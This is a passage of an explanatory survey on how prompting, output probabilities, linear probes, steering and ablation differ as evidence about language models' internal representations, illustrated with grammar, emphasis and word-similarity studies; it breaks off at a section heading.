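# What Prompting Can and Cannot Show About a Language Model's Internal Representations

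## Prompts, probabilities, probes and interventions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce a reply. Training adjusts the network's weights, often many billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a huge body of text. Engineers don't decide in advance what the weights will store, so researchers have to find out after training.

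Many researchers ask whether a model has an internal representation of something, such as the streets of a city or the truth of a sentence. A representation here means a pattern in the network's internal numbers that carries information about a thing and that the network uses to compute its output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) adds a condition from philosophical theories of representation, that the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing.

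The quickest way to look for a representation is prompting, which means giving the model text and reading only the text it returns. Measuring and changing the model's internal numbers takes longer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into behavioral (what the model outputs), representational (what information its internals carry) and mechanistic (whether the network uses that information) levels. It rates mechanistic evidence as the strongest for claims about machine cognition, but also as scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights.

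### Three strengths of behavioral evidence

Behavioral evidence is anything an observer can learn from a model's outputs. The weakest kind is a single reply to a single prompt. That reply may depend on the prompt's wording or on chance, since most systems pick tokens partly at random.

Asking a question in many different wordings, and sampling several replies to each, gives a firmer result. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends treating a model's correctness as a distribution over equivalent wordings. An evaluator can then report how many questions the model gets right under every wording, on average across wordings, and under at least one. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) derives a condition under which "succeeds at least once" and "succeeds every time" rank models in opposite orders. However, in *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven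 models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the reported sensitivity to scoring methods that missed correct answers phrased in unexpected ways.

Where a developer makes a model's probabilities available, they are often more informative than any reply. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model may print "Sydney" while assigning "Canberra" almost the same probability, which a reader can't tell from the printed word alone. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model unable to answer in the format a test requires may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. But probabilities also need careful interpretation. Hua and colleagues criticized scoring by the likelihood of one fixed answer, because a model can spread its probability over several correct phrasings.

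All of this leaves the network unchanged. Fine-tuning, which means training the weights further on new examples, goes beyond prompting even when it is used only to test the model, because it changes the network. Any success may then come from the extra training.

### Activations, probes and steering

Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Pythia-160M, a small open model that researchers often use, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer computes an update to each vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. The vectors at every layer and token position are the model's activations, or hidden states. The letter h stands for one such vector.

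A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences labeled true or false, saves h at a chosen layer for each, and fits a vector w and a number b in the formula

score = w·h + b

so that true sentences get positive scores and false ones negative scores. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Because the score is a weighted sum, this is a linear probe. If it classifies new sentences well, the property is decodable from that layer.

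A simpler way to find a direction for a property such as truth, with no fitting, is to subtract the average activation for the false sentences from the average for the true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why this difference-in-means direction can be better than a fitted one. Fitting a probe means finding the boundary that best separates the two groups, and this tilts w away from the truth direction if the tilt reduces interference from another feature of the sentences. In their experiments, difference-in-means probes classified about as accurately as fitted ones, and their directions had more influence on the model's output.

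Measuring that influence requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change activations and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction for a concept and α sets the strength. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a network, so a steering experiment needs a comparison. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction for correctness shifted a model's results on 617 held-out questions by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and strongest positive settings. A random direction shifted them by −0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

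Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then replaced its activations, one layer and position at a time, with those from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the probability moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The positions that mattered were the city name, the sentence's last word and full stop, and the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model stores whether the whole sentence is true at the last word and full stop. In a better-known intervention, researchers edited the board position encoded in the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from a board game, and its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

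### Two programs that add

Even when a model answers correctly, its answers may not show how it computed them. For example, two programs can add any pair of numbers from 00 to 99 in different ways. One uses a table of 10,000 entries, one for each pair. Given 27 + 35, it finds the matching entry and prints 62. The other adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, stores a carry of 1, then adds 2, 3 and the carry to get 6, so it also prints 62. Because the programs agree on all 10,000 prompts, testing every prompt would not reveal which program is answering.

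A three-digit prompt such as 127 + 235 distinguishes the two programs, because the carrying program returns 362 and the table has no entry for that sum. Prompting can therefore help when the examiner asks something on which the hypotheses differ. But a table with a million entries would pass the three-digit test too. A third program, which starts at the first number and counts up by ones, would give the same answers as the carrying program on sums of any length, though its running time would differ.

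Editing the stored carry distinguishes the carrying program from the table and counting programs, which have no stored carry to change. Changing the 1 to a 0 partway through 27 + 35 makes the carrying program print 52 instead of 62. The specific wrong answer matters because random damage could produce any error, whereas the carrying hypothesis predicts an answer exactly ten too low.

Prompting can distinguish between two hypotheses about a model only if they predict different outputs. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board position perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. They argue that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. No network can hold a table of every possible sentence, though, so a language model's success on varied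 and truly new prompts is evidence against pure memorization. It is harder to rule out shortcuts, or a patchwork of partial rules, that happen to give the right answer on every prompt tested.

### What a probe can get wrong

A probe alone cannot show that an adder carries, because the probe may be computing the carry itself from the input digits. Suppose the table program holds the digits 2, 7, 3 and 5 in memory while it looks up its entry for 27 + 35. A linear probe adds the two final digits and subtracts 9.5, and a positive score indicates a carry. Here the score is 7 + 5 − 9.5 = 2.5. The probe will be right on all 10,000 pairs, even though the program never carries anything. Li and colleagues guard against this case by calling a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input.

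The first worry about any probe is that it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, choosing among 45 tags. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags alone would not have revealed this difference.

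Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. The probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than the one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's probe was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check for probes that succeed through their own capacity.

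A selective probe may still find information that the model does not use. Amnesic probing tests for this by removing a property from the activations and measuring whether the model's performance drops. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT, a model that predicts words from their surroundings. The researchers trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information this way lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56.47%, so general damage from deleting directions explains less than half of the drop.

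Removing information about phrase boundaries, by contrast, did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.00% before and 94.21% after. Before the removal, a probe had identified with 85.12% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer, so their result applies only to the layer they tested. Still, it shows that when a probe can read information at a given layer, the model does not necessarily use it there.

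The removal method can delete too much. To erase grammatical dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, but removing 738 random directions was enough to cut word-prediction accuracy to 12.31%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes more precise erasure for this reason. Many researchers instead delete too little, removing only the single direction their probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a network that stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy stops the probe from detecting y but leaves the second copy intact.

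Jiang found the same pattern in real networks, where a newly trained probe regained the original accuracy after the deletion in every case tested. Removing all the readable directions reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Some representations that had appeared unused were responsible for most of the models' task performance. A null result from deleting a single direction is therefore weak evidence about whether a model needs the information.

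A probe's failure also does not prove that the information is absent. The researcher may have picked the wrong layer, or the network may store the property in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode from a model's activations how a route it had not chosen would continue. The accuracy was 0.521, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Sion rightly treats this result as a limit on what that method could detect in that setting, and leaves open whether the model represented the route.

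### Readable before causal

The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses also appears during training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. At each checkpoint, Xun measured how well a probe could read the answers to simple tasks from the activations, how well the model's output separated right answers from wrong ones, and whether steering along the probe's direction changed the output.

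After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the probe scored at least 0.990 at every model size, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The output improved much more slowly. The largest model's score rose from 0.524 to 0.909, and passed 0.9 only at the final stage. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output away from the right answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

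Xun's subtitle says that representations become readable "before they become causal", but along these directions they hardly ever became causal. Only one of the 48 tests crossed the threshold, and about two would by chance, so that result deserves little weight. The steering result also concerns one direction at a time, and Jiang's two-copy example shows how a model could depend on the same information written elsewhere. A probe that is near-perfect so early in training may even be detecting surface features of the prompts, much as the carry probe detected the digits. A repeat on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave weaker evidence of the same pattern.

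Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, independently support the claim about what probes can read. In Pythia-410M, a probe's ability to tell whether the coming verb should be singular or plural, measured by selectivity, rose fastest around training step 297, while the model's accuracy on verb agreement rose fastest around step 1,414. They did not test whether the model used the information the probe read.

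A direction from which a property can be read sometimes also controls that property, but this has to be tested case by case. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction for a language reliably changed the language in which several families of models replied, although deleting the direction did not completely erase the information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports small tests on a signal for whether an answer would be correct. Seven ways of choosing a steering direction all changed the outputs, but not as intended.

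### Four mismatches

What a model says and what it contains can come apart in four ways, and the adding programs can illustrate each of them.

1. Success without the supposed structure. The table program gives every two-digit sum correctly and never carries.
2. Failure despite the structure. A carrying program with a two-digit display computes 62 + 71 correctly and shows 33.
3. A false self-report. Asked how it works, the table program prints "I carry the one", because someone stored that sentence as its reply.
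4. A true self-report that rests on other evidence. The carrying program prints the same stored sentence. The sentence is now accurate, but it would have appeared whatever the program did inside, so it gives no sign of privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer of the same inputs and outputs lacks.

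## Grammar: asking for a judgment and measuring one

Linguists often study what a speaker knows about grammar by asking whether a sentence sounds right. In 2023, several researchers asked language models the same kind of question and drew strong conclusions from the answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) discusses two examples. Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with infrequent constructions, and concluded that it showed "a critical lack of understanding even of high-frequency words". The linguist Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better, and used its answers as part of his argument that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition.

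Both arguments rely on the inference that a model that answers wrongly lacks the knowledge. Hu and Levy object that a model may follow the grammatical rule whenever it produces text and still answer wrongly, because it fails to report what the rule implies about a sentence quoted in its prompt. They call this reporting ability metalinguistic judgment, meaning judgment about language as opposed to use of it.

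### The keys to the cabinet

An English verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, even when another noun is closer to the verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", although "cabinet" is singular. A researcher can test whether a model follows this rule by giving it those five words and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The model only has to continue the text, which is what it was trained to do.

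The prompting version puts "Here is a sentence:" before the same words and "What word is most likely to come next?" after them. The researcher again compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same two probabilities as before, because the question is about the same prediction it made the first time, but training doesn't guarantee this. Because the researcher reads probabilities in both versions, the comparison isolates the effect of asking the model about a sentence instead of letting it continue the sentence.

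The direct method also works for whole sentences. The researcher multiplies the probabilities of a sentence's successive tokens to get the probability of the sentence, then checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". Linguists call two sentences like these, which differ only in the feature being tested, a minimal pair.

Hu and Levy ran four experiments, which move step by step away from plain next-word prediction.

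| Task | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large ..." | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items |
| Choose between two words | "The archer released the ..." (arrow or interview) | 395 pairs |
| Judge one sentence | Is "Every child have studied" good English? | 735 pairs |
| Choose between two sentences | "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" | the same 735 pairs |

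They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In each experiment they compared the direct method with three prompts: a simple question next to the sentence, an instruction that began "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put more words between the sentence and the model's answer.

The direct method almost always gave the best results. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better after the instruction, and two of the GPT models, which did relatively well with one of the prompts when choosing between words. Prompted models were more accurate when they saw both sentences of a pair than when they judged one alone. Hu and Levy correlated the strength of each model's preferences under the two methods, item by item. The correlation was weaker for prompts less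 like a direct measurement and for tasks less like predicting the next word.

The single-sentence experiment gives the direct method an advantage, because the prompted model had to say yes or no to each sentence by itself while the direct method still compared the two sentences' probabilities. The last experiment is fairer because both methods get the pair, and the direct method also did better there.

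Hu and Levy conclude that a failure on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical generalization. They could not show that ChatGPT had the knowledge Katzir found missing, because OpenAI gave no access to token probabilities for its chat models. They also tried only three kinds of prompt, none with worked examples. But inferring missing grammar from a wrong answer requires prompting and probability measurements to agree, and they often disagreed on the models where Hu and Levy could compare them.

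### Why asking is harder for small models

Developmental psychologists face the same problem with children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or forget part of it. Infants of six to nine months look toward objects that an adult names, long before they can say the names themselves. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) apply the psychologists' concept of task demands to language models. Task demands are the challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, presenting sums as a story adds task demands to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

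Hu and Frank compared a more demanding and a less demanding test in each of four areas. For grammar, the less demanding test compared the probabilities the model gave to paired sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The more demanding test showed the model both sentences, in each order, and asked it to answer 1 or 2. For next-word prediction, they likewise compared the model's direct probabilities with its answers to a question. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose from a fixed set.

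The more demanding test gave lower scores in all four areas. Hu and Frank found the largest gaps between the two tests in models with fewer parameters and less training, so testing small models by asking them makes them look worse than they are. The size of the gap in grammar is less certain, since Hu and Frank used only one wording of the question.

If the difficulty lies in handling the question, the gap should close as models get better at following instructions. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs. Comparing probabilities gave more accurate results for models below 70 billion parameters, but asking for a judgment worked better for models of 70 billion or more. Hu and Levy's result that direct measurement does better therefore describes smaller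 and older models, and there is no reason to expect it of the largest ones today.

### Right answers that do not track the probabilities

High accuracy under both methods suggests that a large model's answers draw on the same grammatical knowledge as its writing. Song and colleagues tested this by turning each method's preference into a number. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct preference is

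ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The prompted preference, ΔMeta, is the log probability of the answer ("1" or "2") that picks S₁ minus that of the answer that picks S₂, averaged over both orders of the sentences. A positive value means a preference for S₁, and a larger value means a stronger preference.

The two methods agreed surprisingly little about which pairs a model got right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect, was around 0.25. If a model got 90% of pairs right under each method and the errors were unrelated, the methods would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86.5%, and about a third of the model's errors under one method would also be errors under the other.

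Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model. The comparison needs a near-identical model because the differences between two dissimilar models would be enough to make each one's answers predict its own probabilities better. The models they tested included versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in the random numbers that set their starting weights. If a model used its own probabilities to answer the question, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict the other version's.

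They found no such advantage on the 294 pairs where models disagreed enough to make the test informative. A second experiment on word prediction, which included strings of random words with no correct continuation, gave the same result. Even within one model, the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect for grammar never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues later use this result to argue against privileged access. For grammar, they conclude that the models' answers draw on real knowledge, but that it is distinct from the knowledge that determines sentence probabilities.

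That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. Two noisy measurements of the same knowledge would also agree poorly, especially on difficult pairs, and correlations this low make an advantage hard to detect. The experiment does rule out the simple account in which a model answers a question about a sentence by looking up the probability it assigns to that sentence.

### When a bad sentence is more probable than a good one

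The direct method also has a weakness, because a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make that mistake, and the sentence is almost certainly more common than a correct one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates the problem with eight strings, made by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People talk about the moon far more often than about several moons, so an ungrammatical version of the common message, such as "The moon emerge", may be more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge". A minimal pair avoids this by holding the message fixed, so "The moon emerges" is compared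 only with "The moon emerge". But this shows only which of two sentences is better, and linguists also want to know whether a single sentence is grammatical.

A probe can score the grammaticality of a single sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes on six models to separate the originals from the damaged copies, then tested the probes on sentences written by linguists. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in 88% of the minimal pairs in BLiMP, a large English benchmark, while probability was higher for the grammatical sentence in 75%. The difference was greater when the sentences were not in pairs. The probe then scored 0.79 at separating good sentences from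 bad ones and probability scored 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly, with worked examples in the prompt, and the probes outperformed the answers on every model and dataset. The probe's results did not simply track how probable the sentence was. Probability was better than the probe at separating sensible sentences, such as "The actor won the award", from odd but grammatical ones, such as "The actor won the battle". It was also slightly better in some areas of grammar, such as distinguishing "The cats licked themselves" from "The cats licked itself".

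In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) examined 25 models with the difference-in-means method described earlier. On minimal pairs, their probe ranged from 13.4 percentage points worse than probability to 6.9 points better, and it did best in the larger models. The probe did better in some areas of grammar in nearly every model, and probability did better in others, so Li and Kim call the two measures complementary.

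Li and Kim also ran a stricter test of whether the probe was detecting probability. They fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In another test, the signal appeared at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical but not at the word before. These results are good reasons to think that something close to grammaticality can be decoded from the activations. Neither team changed the activations to see whether the model's output would change as well, so their results don't show whether the models use this information.

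### Emphasis in a 2026 model

Most of the comparisons so far involve models from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared prompting and probing on a newer model, Qwen3.8 27B, in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*. They studied a different part of language, the emphasis that a person reading aloud gives to each word. They used audiobook recordings in which software had assigned every word one of three levels of emphasis based on its pitch, loudness and duration. The model saw only the text.

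| Method | Labeled words available to it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | about 2 million | 62.0% |
| Linear probe, embedding layer | about 2 million | 62.9% |
| Linear probe, best layer | about 2 million | 66.7% |
| Prompt without examples | none | 58.6% |
| Prompt with 500 example utterances | roughly 9,000 | 62.0% |

The embedding layer encodes each word without its context, so a probe there can learn little more than which words people usually stress. A probe on the best layer scores 3.8 points higher, and that gain must come from context. Even with 500 examples, the prompted model does only as well as a table that lists each word's most common label.

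The gap between probe and prompt is 4.7 points, but a stronger classifier does almost as well without the language model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave each word a fixed vector of random numbers, which carries no knowledge from any model, and trained a small recurrent network on those vectors. It reached 66.6%. The same network reached 67.8% on Qwen's activations and 66.5% on its embeddings. Any classifier can therefore learn most of what it gets right here from the words and the labels.

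The probe also had over 200 times as many labeled words as the longest prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that these labels don't help the model, because the probe is a measuring instrument and training it doesn't change the model. They consider the proper control to be the same probe on the embedding layer. They also adjusted the prompted model's label probabilities with up to 500 more labeled utterances, in case misplaced boundaries between levels explained its errors, but accuracy rose only from 62.0% to 62.3%.

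Their reply is convincing about what the activations contain, but less so about what the model can report. The prompted model had to infer, from a few thousand words, a labeling scheme that software had derived from one reader's voice. The labels for two people reading the same text matched on only 63.8% of words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the model is probably reporting a plausible reading of the sentence, whereas the labels record a particular performance. If so, part of the gap reflects a difference between two notions of emphasis.

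A further test gives better evidence that the answers leave something out. The test used 948 words that readers stress in some places and not in others, and measured how well each method told those places apart, with 0.5 as chance. The probe scored 0.69 and the embedding layer 0.52. The prompted model scored 0.53 without examples and 0.63 with 500. The score with 500 examples is about 63% of the way from the embedding layer's score to the probe's, so the model's answers did use context. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis state that by "represent" they mean only that emphasis is decodable, and they did not test whether Qwen uses the information when it writes.

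### Readable structure does not predict good grammar

If probes measure grammatical knowledge, models should be better at grammar when sentence structure is easier to read from their activations. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are old", the tree links "cabinet" to "keys" and "keys" to the rest of the clause. For each model, they compared the probes' accuracy on BLiMP's grammatical sentences with how often the model gave those sentences a higher probability than their ungrammatical partners.

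The probes' success hardly predicted the models' success. For the best-known type of probe, differences in accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation between models, which is not statistically significant. For the probe that identifies which word governs which, they accounted for none. Among individual areas of grammar, only the agreement of words like "themselves" showed a significant relation. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that one, because a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning predicted performance on irregular word forms just as convincingly, though it had nothing to do with grammar. (Unlike the control tasks described earlier, this control guards against a coincidence between models.)

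They also looked at single sentences with difficult verb agreement and similar constructions, checking whether the probe found the link that should determine the right answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of four test sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only about 40 to 60% of cases, close to what coin flips would give.

This result means that a high probing score for syntax is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar, but it does not show that models ignore sentence structure. A model might encode enough structure to choose the right verb, so that making the structure easier to read would not help further. It might also store the relevant link in a form that these probes miss. The result is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues and of Li and Kim, who decoded whether a sentence is grammatical, not how its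 words connect.

Interventions would provide stronger evidence, but their results for syntax are mixed. As the previous section described, removing part-of-speech information from BERT badly damaged its word predictions. In a 2021 study cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker and colleagues edited the syntactic information a probe had found and changed some models' outputs as predicted, but the effect did not hold reliably across models or probes.

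### What counts as knowledge of grammar

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and uses the wrong verb still knows the rule, and will often correct the mistake when given time. Katzir argues that the distinction does not apply to language models, and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". On this view, extra time would not help a model, because the network computes the same probabilities from the same text every time.

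Hu and Levy suggest that a model has something like competence, in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and something like performance, in its replies to questions about them. They add that giving a model examples in the prompt, or letting it write out its reasoning first, can correct its errors. The effect of written reasoning weakens Katzir's point about time, since a model that writes more before answering also computes more. None of this settles whether sentence probabilities are the right place to look for competence, and the results from Song and colleagues' largest models make it harder to dismiss the answers as a degraded version of the probabilities.

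Comparing the probabilities of minimal pairs is the best of the three measures for claims about the grammar a model uses when it writes. A model chooses its words according to these same probabilities, so a preference for "are" over "is" directly affects its text. A probe cannot establish that connection without an intervention, and the low agreement Song and colleagues found shows that a correct answer to a question does not establish it either. But the preference is still behavioral evidence, so it does not show how the model arrives at the correct verb.

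In a 2024 reply to Hu and colleagues, Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued that using sentence probabilities holds models to a different standard from people, whose grammar linguists test by asking for judgments. This is a serious objection when the aim is to compare a model with a human speaker, because people can usually say whether a single sentence is acceptable, and sentence probabilities are a poor guide to that. Prompting is the right test for someone choosing a model to correct students' essays, because its answers are what matter.

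The grammaticality probe may be the strongest alternative to minimal pairs. In the larger models, it separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones more cleanly than probability does, and it is less affected by what the sentences mean, so it comes closer to what linguists mean by grammaticality. If steering along the probe's direction made a model write more or less grammatically without changing the content, the case for the probe would be stronger than the case for minimal pairs.

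## Word meanings: recovering internal similarities from answers

Prompts can understate a model's knowledge of grammar, but better questions may reveal more. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defends prompting as a science in its own right. It compares language models to a new kind of organism, because they are trained rather than programmed, and calls prompting the behavioral science of that organism. It argues that if we met an intelligent alien species, we could learn things from simple card games that we could not learn from dissection.

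Holtzman and Tan distinguish prompt engineering, the search for the wording that works best on one task, from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim. They count reading a model's output probabilities as prompting, so their defense of prompting covers behavioral evidence in general.

Much of Holtzman and Tan's case is historical. Researchers discovered by prompting that large models can pick up a new task from a few examples and solve more math problems when they write out the steps. Developers later built written reasoning into the training of new models. Holtzman and Tan write that interpretability "has, so far, largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". Probes fit this description, since a researcher has to choose a property before training a probe to find it.

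Prompting alone can also provide evidence about how a model works. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Holtzman and Tan cite a study by McCoy and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. A program that counted along the alphabet would handle every shift equally well, so the result is evidence that GPT-4 wasn't using that method.

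Holtzman and Tan's claim about interpretability is too strong. They themselves cite work on small networks trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers examined the internals of these networks and found that the networks convert addition into rotation around a circle. As with the two adding programs, no prompt would have revealed this. Holtzman and Tan do see the two approaches as complementary, with prompting finding regularities for interpretability to explain.

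### Asking how similar two things are

To learn how a model organizes what it knows, researchers have borrowed a method from cognitive psychology. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how psychologists ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of colors, then use the ratings to reconstruct a map of the colors, such as the color wheel.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models gave high ratings to pairs close in value and also to pairs with digits in common, such as 785 and 685. Closeness in value and shared digits together explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 61% for closeness in value alone.

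The researchers then used linear probes to recover both kinds of similarity from the activations of one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. They took these activations from the end of the rating prompt, just before the model answers. The probes therefore show what information is available for the rating, but the model may represent numbers differently in other tasks.

In a practical test, models had to choose which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration, for example 685 or 791 parts per million when the target was 785. On three-digit problems, GPT-4o wrongly picked the tube whose number shared more digits with the target only 0.02% of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B did so 11% of the time. Yet shared digits alone explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's similarity ratings and only 11% in Llama-3.1-70B's, so the ratings may partly reflect how each model interprets the word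 "similar".

### From answers to a similarity matrix

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's answers can recover its internal similarities between words. The study ran over 17.5 million trials of two tasks across eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns.

In the forced-choice task, the prompt gives a cue word and 16 candidates, and the model picks the two most closely related to the cue. For the cue "dog", a list that includes "banana", "violin", "cat" and "leash" should yield "cat" and "leash". For each cue, the researchers divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 lists, so every noun appeared exactly once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the prompt gives only the cue and asks for five associated words. The researchers ran this task 126 times per cue, which produced about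 as many answers as forced choice.

The researchers counted how often the model gave each answer to each cue, and treated two cues as similar if their counts were similar. If a model picks "fur", "pet" and "vet" for both "dog" and "cat", this method treats the two cues as similar even if the model never picks "cat" for "dog". The similarities for all pairs of nouns form a table called a similarity matrix.

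This method makes similarity the same in both directions, so it couldn't show that a model treats "dog" as closer to "cat" than "cat" is to "dog". The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgments break the rules of distance, including symmetry.

The researchers built a second matrix from the hidden states. They ran each model on text containing a noun, such as "What is the meaning of the word dog?", and saved the vector at that noun. They then computed the similarity between every pair of nouns' vectors. They did this at every layer and with four kinds of context. For one kind, they averaged each noun's vectors over 50 sentences from the web.

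Activations and counts of answers are different kinds of numbers, so we can't match them one by one. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brain recordings with computer models, and *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced a way around it. The method describes each system by the distances between its responses to a set of items, then compares the two sets of distances (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2014). A small example with made-up similarities shows how this works.

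| Pair | From hidden states (made up) | From answers (made up) |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| dog, leash | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| cat, leash | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.97. The values from the answers are all lower, but they put the pairs in the same order, with similar gaps between them. If those values had been 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 instead, the correlation would be −0.74. Schiekiera and colleagues computed the same kind of correlation over 500,000 pairs of nouns.

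### How much the answers recovered

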